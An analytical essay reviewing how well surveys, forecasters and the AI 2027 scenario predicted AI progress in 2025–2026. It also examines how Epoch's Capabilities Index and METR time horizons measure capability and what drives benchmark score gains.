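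The overall median FrontierMath forecast of 40% makes the respondents look slightly more accurate than they were, because it pools two groups. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. Those earlier forecasts were much too low, while the larger group who answered after the announcement forecast slightly too high.

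Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The OSWorld outcome was 66.3% when Epoch first published its analysis. The maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so this was not the same version of the test that forecasters had made predictions about. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while Epoch's own testing gave the model no more than 18.7%.

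### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and revenue

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level puzzles that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch found two likely reasons why the forecasts were 20 points too low. Some respondents relied on how hard the puzzles seemed and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since these would suggest that their models were dangerous and attract scrutiny.

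The organisers also gave respondents an outdated starting point. They listed the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error. We can't know that respondents would have reasoned this way, but many forecasters do start from the last number they see.

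On SWE-bench, by contrast, the best score was lower than forecast. Respondents pointed out that developers worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch considers these good arguments and is slightly puzzled that the best score didn't get closer to 90%. Together, all the models Epoch has tested had solved only 87% of the problems.

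The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Respondents may have misread the question, which asked for a run rate, and predicted sales over the whole of 2025 instead. Epoch doubts that this explains much of the gap, because the survey quoted run rates as the starting values. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to a run rate and only two to full-year revenue.

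An outdated starting figure contributed more to the error. The $4.7 billion total used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give almost $22 billion from the correct starting figure and remove about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated a doubling or tripling.

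Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. For SWE-bench, 87% did, so respondents were, if anything, too cautious about that benchmark.

The forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem barely changed, while forecasters had expected it to grow about fivefold. Some had thought that job losses and worries about safety would make AI a leading public issue within the year.

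Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for an increase in the cybersecurity level, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. But OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. The organisers eventually settled it as a yes. They abandoned a similar question about persuasion because OpenAI had dropped the category.

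### Agreeing about scores without agreeing about AGI

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but Epoch found hardly any difference in the two groups' accuracy. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2. The later group averaged 0.06 and the 2030 group −0.01, a gap easily explained by chance.

Part of the explanation is that someone can expect AGI late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. For example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued publicly that it is decades away. According to Epoch, they disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. If both expected a model to score 80% on a set of programming problems next year, and it did, neither would have to change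 his mind about AGI. Lifland might take the score as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research, while Erdil might think that most of what makes a researcher useful lies outside the test.

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), Lifland writes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. The caveat is warranted because people who expected human-level AI later predicted the scores just as well, so the same results support their dates too.

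Economic forecasts show a similar gap between expected capability and expected effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. All five groups expected large gains in AI capability by 2030, but economic growth of only about 2.5%. A high benchmark score in 2026 would hardly surprise these groups, and it would be weak evidence on whether their growth forecast was right.

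### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* forecasts much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published it in April 2025 as a story about a fictional company that fully automates its coding and then, during 2027, develops AI far beyond human ability. Because the story contains many numbers and dates, the project could later check it against events.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

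The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead combined the predictions within each category and then compared categories, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gives between 58% and 66%. They consider computing power a weaker sign of the pace of AI progress than direct evidence of capability.

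The results varied widely between categories:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the authors predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The 80% time horizon for coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the authors' forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

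The lowest grade, a 17% pace, was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research and development. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, explained that this mostly reflected a change of mind about where uplift had started. In a hypothetical example, the authors believe AI made programmers 1.2 times as fast in early 2025 and predict 1.4 times by the end of the year. They then learn that it started at 1.0 and rose to 1.2. Uplift grew by as much as they predicted, but it shows no growth against their original starting estimate. Something close to this happened after METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In AI Futures Project comments, the authors say their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their earlier estimate for the start of the year.

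The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the headline figure of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors think it would come somewhat later still, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), another review of the scenario, sounds much more positive. It reports that by the end of September 2025, essentially every prediction for August had come true and progress was only "weeks, not months" behind. But the scenario was then only six months old, and covering five months of it in six is a pace of 83%, so the two assessments differ by less than their tone suggests. At a constant pace below 100%, the delay is small early on and grows with time.

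In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used about 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the authors had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which they had done badly, and had split uplift into public and internal figures. Their biggest error was again about public concern, although they suspect that the poll they had chosen measured it poorly. They also conceded that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China's leaders merge the country's AI projects and concentrate on acquiring computing power, seems to have been wrong.

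Falling behind *AI 2027* is weaker evidence of a disappointing year than it may seem. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but faster than the authors' medians by the time they published it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project titled a November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

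Kokotajlo and two colleagues also did well on questions set by others, in the AI Digest survey. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 ranked forecasters, and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3. The two colleagues came 10th and 16th. Only staff who agreed to be named are included here, so the project's average may be lower.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a lot of room for judgment, even when they are honest about it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions each year, recorded two hits, three misses and five "partials" for its 2025 forecasts. Its success rate is 20% if partials count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. Its editors advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

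### A more cautious panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). FRI also puts its questions to members of the public.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating benchmark progress, and it had found the same in earlier work on three other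 tests.

A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. By that count, the new model added only two problems to what AI could already do. This is a good reason not to read much into the jump, but the forecast was about the best single model, and the panel was clearly wrong about that.

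The panel did better on time horizons, at least in the short run. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what the longest 80% time horizon on software tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's forecast and close to the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

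The experts' longer-term forecast looks harder to defend. The median expert expected models to have an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The experts' forecasts had models going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months of 2026, but allowed several years to go from 3.4 to eight, though each step is slightly more than one doubling. The median answers may have come from different people, so no single expert need have held both views, but as a group they expected the trend to continue until December and then slow sharply. Superforecasters put the eight-hour mark at 2028, and the public at 2037.

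The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert thinks such agreement is 80% likely. The date is twenty years later than the AI Digest respondents' median for human-level machines, but the definitions differ, so differences in optimism don't explain the whole gap. FRI's definition requires a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

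Wording can also change what a forecast appears to mean. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists to predict what share of other panellists would eventually vote for each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, as the best match for events. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Critics in the discussion of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. FRI later changed the text of its report.

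### One result, two verdicts

Forecasts of the 80% time horizon show how far apart a cautious and an aggressive baseline can be. FRI's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours, for the same date if progress runs at the scenario's speed. If the result falls between those two figures, one reviewer could write that AI had again surprised the experts, and another that the *AI 2027* scenario was proving wrong. A record of 12 hours on 31 December, for example, would be more than three times the experts' forecast but only a tenth of the scenario's.

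Revenue in 2025 was an exception, because it exceeded the forecasts. The survey's median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined run rate of $16 billion, and *AI 2027* projected $18 billion for the leading company alone. OpenAI reached about $20 billion by itself.

### The forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and the answers will be the values on 31 December. Manifold, where people bet with play money, opened markets on some of the same questions. These markets show what bettors thought in March.

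Bettors in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* favoured a range of 170 to 175, giving it a 29% chance. That range would mean a rise of about 15 to 20 points from the record of 155.1 at the end of 2025, slightly more than the trend of 14. The record rose 7.4 points by June, and another rise of that size would take it to about 170. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, bettors gave roughly even odds that the time horizon would be doubling in less than four months.

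Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, was more conservative in January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, pointed to just under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had recently accelerated, but by early March she thought even that was clearly too low.

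Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving each of five about an 80% chance and each of the others about a 20% chance. She checked them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Among the easier five, AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. It had not clearly shown that it could organise a child's birthday party or produce a coherent four-minute film. Among the harder five, planning a wedding remained far off, and AI had arguably managed only a publishable mathematics paper. It had found the proofs but might not have explained them well enough for a journal.

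If Cotra's probabilities were right, she should expect AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, with more than four months left, it had completed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but didn't think this should automatically raise her odds of much larger changes. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

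## How fast did measured capability rise, and why does the answer depend on the scale?

Forecasters who extrapolated trends into 2026 mostly relied on one of two graphs. Manifold's bettors were predicting the ECI, whose record score has risen in almost a straight line since late 2024. Cotra began with METR's time horizons, which have risen more and more steeply. Both graphs cover many of the same models over the same months, but the ECI graph suggests steady improvement and the METR graph suggests explosive growth.

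### How the ECI combines different tests

A score of 40% on a hard test is more impressive than 40% on an easy one. To separate the ability of the model from the difficulty of the test, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Epoch AI uses their method for the ECI. A model's expected score is

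score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark should score about 27%, and a model two units above it about 88%. If α is 2, half those distances produce the same scores.

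The formula lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scored 50% on an easy test and model B scored 50% on a hard one. A third model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the easy test lies two units below the third model and the hard test lies one unit above it. A is level with the easy test and B with the hard one, so B is three units more capable than A.

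Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a program to find the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They did not give it the models' release dates or the computing power that went into them, so the steady rise over time in the results was not built into the method.

Epoch could freely choose two of the ECI's scores because the predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability (C) and difficulty (D), or if these are all doubled and every slope (α) is halved. Ho and colleagues instead gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the published ECI, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 ECI points.

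Single benchmarks give such different impressions of a year because the same rise in capability adds more percentage points on some tests than on others, and fewer when a model's score is already high. At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, capability rises by about 0.59 units annually. That raises a score from 50% to 64% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 91% on one with a slope of 4. A model that already scores 88% on the first benchmark would reach only 93%.

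The method works less well at the extremes. Almost every model scores near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and near zero the curve is so flat that a big difference in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

### The yearly gains, and how firm they are

The ECI gains of 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025 come from Epoch AI's September 2026 figures. An older edition, with data up to December 2025, gives 16.5 and 11.7. Most scores differ by less than about a point between editions, which matters little over a year but can change which model is ahead. The older edition puts Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, while the newer one puts GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point.

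Uncertainty about each score is a bigger problem. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, the record-holder at the end of 2023, a 90% confidence interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, the record-holder at the end of 2024, and 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the record-holder at the end of 2025. Combining the ends of these intervals gives a gain of 11 to 23 points in 2024 and 9 to 16 in 2025. These ranges overstate the uncertainty, because two errors are unlikely to be that large and in opposite directions. But they overlap a lot, so the slowdown from a gain of 16.5 points in 2024 to 12.4 in 2025 is less certain than it looks.

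Progress in 2026 stayed close to the trend until the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the trend line for its release date was at 165.3. The record then seemed to jump in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores. That is about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and just outside the likely range in Epoch's September projection.

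Some of this jump may come from a change in the scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical method for the ECI on 4 November, five days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Globaia's chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, but Epoch's September table had it at 126. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still fixed at 130, the gap between these two old models has doubled from about four points to eight, though neither model has changed. The new method may also have stretched the top of the scale. Subtracting the December 2025 score of 155.1 from 174 would therefore mix scores from two different scales, and a fair figure for 2026 needs both scores from the same edition of the index.

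Globaia also says that AI capability "is accelerating faster than any prior general-purpose technology on record". The ECI can't support this claim because it doesn't measure earlier technologies such as steam engines or electric motors.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human, usually by timing people who attempt it. The shortest are single actions that take seconds and the longest take many hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks.

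For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs, β is the slope and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside the brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

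Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. The model should succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Both lengths are two doublings from an hour, so the two probabilities are equally far from 50%.

The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch infers difficulty from how well models score, while METR bases it on how long humans take.

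The choice of human therefore matters. On jobs from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were roughly ten times as fast as the outside programmers it had hired to provide timings. A job that takes a newcomer five hours may take someone who knows the code half an hour. If METR had timed people who were faster by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratios between horizons wouldn't change. METR's growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that AI can now do "five-hour tasks".

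Fitting one curve to all the tasks also means that failing short tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. These failures flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter.

### A doubling time depends on when you start counting

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks and results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 2.4 times, or once every 113 days. METR's older set of tasks gives similar horizons, 56 and 289 minutes, and a doubling time of 115 days.

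A precise figure for the doubling time is misleading. In the older results, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Even if 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was exactly 56 minutes, the doubling time between the two models could have been anywhere from 61 to 285 days. The task set had too few long tasks to narrow that range.

METR gets a steadier estimate by fitting a line through many models, but that estimate depends on which models it includes. The table applies three of METR's doubling times from January 2026 to Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon.

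| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The choice of reference class changes the forecast. If Cotra had used only the models since 2024, her starting figure for the end of 2026 would have been more than three days of continuous human work instead of just under 20 hours. The longer record contains more models, so one unusual release affects the trend less, but it begins with GPT-2, which could do only tasks that take a person a couple of seconds. Models from the last two years are more like the next ones, but there are fewer of them, and a trend fitted to them may reflect a temporary burst rather than a lasting change.

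METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. At a doubling time of 113 days, a 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress.

The more serious limit is that METR has too few long tasks. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, and in spring 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the measure can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down over the rest of 2026. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) already calls the measure saturated.

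### Was 2025 slower than 2024?

The table compares the two years on both measures. The ECI scores are from Epoch's September 2026 edition. Each horizon is the longest 50% horizon in METR's older results for any model released by the end of that year.

| End of year | ECI record | Points gained | Longest horizon | Minutes gained | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126.2 | | 8.6 minutes | | |
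| 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 39.2 minutes | 30.6 | 4.6 times |
| 2025 | 155.1 | 12.4 | 288.9 minutes | 249.7 | 7.4 times |

Progress in 2025 was a quarter slower than in 2024 when measured in ECI points, but eight times faster when measured in minutes on METR's graph. Much of this contrast comes from how the two graphs are drawn. Anything that doubles at a constant rate adds more each year than it did the year before, so a larger gain in minutes doesn't show that progress accelerated. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space, METR's curve would be much closer to a straight line.

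Ho and colleagues tested how closely the two measures match. They used about 60% of the models that had a METR horizon to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then checked it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and scores on SWE-bench Verified were worse than useless for predicting horizons. The fitted relationship was

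horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each additional unit of capability therefore multiplies the horizon by about 40. The horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points. At the trend of 14 points a year, it would double every 117 days, close to the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The straight line in ECI and the exponential curve in the horizon largely show the same progress on different scales.

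METR's time horizon and the ECI still disagree about which year was faster. The horizon grew 4.6 times in 2024 and 7.4 times in 2025, so METR's results show faster progress in 2025 even after allowing for exponential growth. If the horizon doubled with every 4.5-point gain on the ECI, the ECI gains would predict growth of about 13 times in 2024 and 7 times in 2025. That prediction is close for 2025 but far too high for 2024.

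The likely cause is o1, which held both records at the end of 2024. Much of the ECI's data comes from exam-like questions, where o1's long reasoning helped it most. METR's tasks require a model to act as an agent, which was o1's weakness. Epoch's older edition also lists o1 at high reasoning effort, while METR's result is for medium. If this explanation is right, reasoning models got better at exams in 2024 and at longer jobs in 2025, so which year looks better depends on whether someone cares about exams or wants an agent. But o1's horizon could have been anywhere from 18 to 84 minutes, so chance may account for some of the difference.

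### Does AI capability have a scale at all?

Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. A scale with equal steps like these is called an interval scale. Exam marks are not an interval scale. A pupil who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but the marks don't show that she is 50% better, or that the gap in ability between them equals the gap between pupils who score four and two.

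To say that AI progress sped up or slowed down, one needs a scale on which each step represents the same gain in capability, and test results alone can't establish one. One can change the capability numbers in any way that keeps the models in the same order. If the curve relating capability to score on each benchmark changes to compensate, the predicted scores stay exactly the same, so no test result can show which set of numbers is right.

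The choice of scale can change whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. The record ECI score was 16.5 points above its end-of-2023 level by the end of 2024 and 28.9 points above it by the end of 2025, so it rose less in 2025 (12.4 points) than in 2024. Squaring these distances gives 272 and 835. The models stay in the same order, but the gain is now larger in 2025 (563) than in 2024 (272).

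Epoch avoids this by assuming that every benchmark follows the logistic curve and that only the slope and difficulty vary. The curve then determines how many units a gain in score represents. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. This is a reasonable convention rather than an empirical finding about AI. A user who needs near-perfect answers may value the second gain far more.

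The exact curve probably matters less than this suggests. Other sensible S-shaped curves would move neighbouring models closer together or further apart without changing the overall pattern much. Even ignoring the spacing entirely barely changes it, because ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. This is only partly reassuring, because a ranking is a poor measure of speed. A company could add a hundred places to it by releasing one improvement in a hundred tiny stages.

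Time horizons may have the same problem. A minute is always the same length, but equal increases in minutes may not be equal increases in capability. METR's corrected horizon is 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. If minutes measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

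Human ability is a more plausible scale for measuring progress. A problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon might take a bright teenager months, since the teenager would have to learn the mathematics first. On many kinds of test, a modest difference in ability can multiply the time a person needs. Steady improvement in AI would then produce exponentially growing time horizons, because human completion times rise so steeply on hard tasks. The claim that a doubled horizon is twice as valuable, because employers pay for time, would need evidence about the economy.

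Benchmark designers have little use for a test that every model passes or every model fails, so they choose tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models, and the tests change as the models do. Many new benchmarks since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. As an index adds these tests, it gives more weight to the skills in which new models have improved most, so its record may rise faster even if the average over all skills doesn't.

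Some comparisons avoid these problems. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In Epoch's table it scored just above the record set in February and just below the one set in March, so it was four to five months behind the frontier. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that lag, because it depends only on the order of the models. Lags are useful for comparing companies or countries, but they can't show whether the frontier moved faster in 2024 or 2025.

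### The evidence for an acceleration in 2024

Epoch still considers ECI trends very useful for detecting acceleration. Its older edition extended the index back to December 2021 and compared fitting the record with one straight line and with two joined lines of different slopes. The two lines fit best when joined at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 85% faster.

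The evidence for a change of pace was fairly strong. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, two connected lines fitted better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the change came somewhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

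That whole range comes before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, though Epoch thinks the shift to reasoning probably caused the acceleration. The date may be early because the method required the two lines to meet. Epoch's later analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. In September, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other, and it is also steeper. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet can't show a sudden jump, so it has to start the faster climb months too early.

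Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a particular date.

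Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. The best fit overall was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with a jump at the start and then progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so it's unclear from the data whether the pace changed once or kept increasing. Epoch also repeated the analysis with the gaps between releases filled in, and found that more frequent releases weren't creating the effect.

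WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is unlike the work developers have recently trained them to do. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

Smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't produce a sudden jump just when a new kind of model appears. The jump is therefore better evidence than the claim that progress became two or three times as fast, which depends on equal steps on the scale representing equal gains in capability.

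A change in the tests is harder to rule out, because it happened at about the same time. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. METR's tasks also change in kind, from very short actions at the easy end to longer projects above them. The ECI and METR's horizons may agree partly because both began to test reasoning more heavily just as models got better at it. WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with this possibility, but equally consistent with Epoch's explanation about training.

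Progress probably did speed up in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. Epoch itself warns that all three measures showing acceleration rely heavily on those two subjects, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

### One number for many abilities

If abilities improve at different rates, even a perfect single scale would hide those differences. ADeLe rates models on 18 abilities separately. It grades how much each test question demands of each ability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular subject. A model's level on an ability is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The grades come from written descriptions of what a question requires, so adding a new model or benchmark needn't shift the scale, whereas it does shift the ECI's. The steps between grades are still a matter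 of judgment.

ADeLe lets us judge a year's progress by how many abilities improved as well as by how much. The two declines that Leech found for o3 could be noise, and they are far too few to establish that progress has become more uneven. But o3's ECI score, which is more than four points above o1's, does not show these declines at all.

Epoch has found with its own methods that models' capabilities are uneven across fields. In September 2026 it calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and a different model led each. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

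Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on tasks with images.

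Despite these exceptions, models that do well on one benchmark strongly tend to do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch has suggested two explanations. Models may have something like general intelligence, which helps with every test. Or companies may work separately on mathematics, coding and every other subject, for instance by buying training data for each, and make sure that a new release improves on all of them.

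The ECI would look the same in both cases, but a 12-point gain would mean different things. If the gain came from a general ability, it should carry over to jobs that no developer has prepared a model for. If it came from developers working through subjects one by one, a user whose job they hadn't covered might notice no improvement.

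## How much of a rise in test scores is real improvement?

A model's score can go up for five reasons. The model may have become more capable across a wide range of tasks. Its training data may have included the questions or answers, which is called contamination. Its developer may have tuned it to that kind of test. It may have a better harness, or more computation to spend on each question. Or the people who run the test may have changed it.

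Most people who ask whether AI has improved mean its general ability. But a better harness (the software around the model) is also real progress for anyone who gets the same harness, and tuning a model for a test helps people whose work resembles that test. Score gains from contamination or changes to the test don't benefit users.

In *AI in 2025*, Leech guesses, with low confidence, that general improvement, contamination and two kinds of narrow training each account for a quarter of the rise in test scores. This leaves out harnesses, computation and changes to the tests. Someone with no evidence favouring any of the four might also assume equal shares.

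Nobody has measured how much of the rise is real improvement. Outsiders rarely see the training data, and even developers can't tell from their own charts, because when test questions slip into the training data, the model's errors fall and its benchmark accuracy rises, just as they would if it had become more capable. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that telling the two apart requires a measurement from outside the training process, such as a set of withheld questions.

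The causes also interact. Suppose a model scores 40%. A better harness alone would raise the score to 50%, and so would a better model in the old harness, but both together would raise it to 80%. Each change adds 10 points on its own, and the other 20 points of the gain appear only when both are made. Those 20 points can't be credited to either change alone, so any percentage split of the gain depends on an arbitrary rule.

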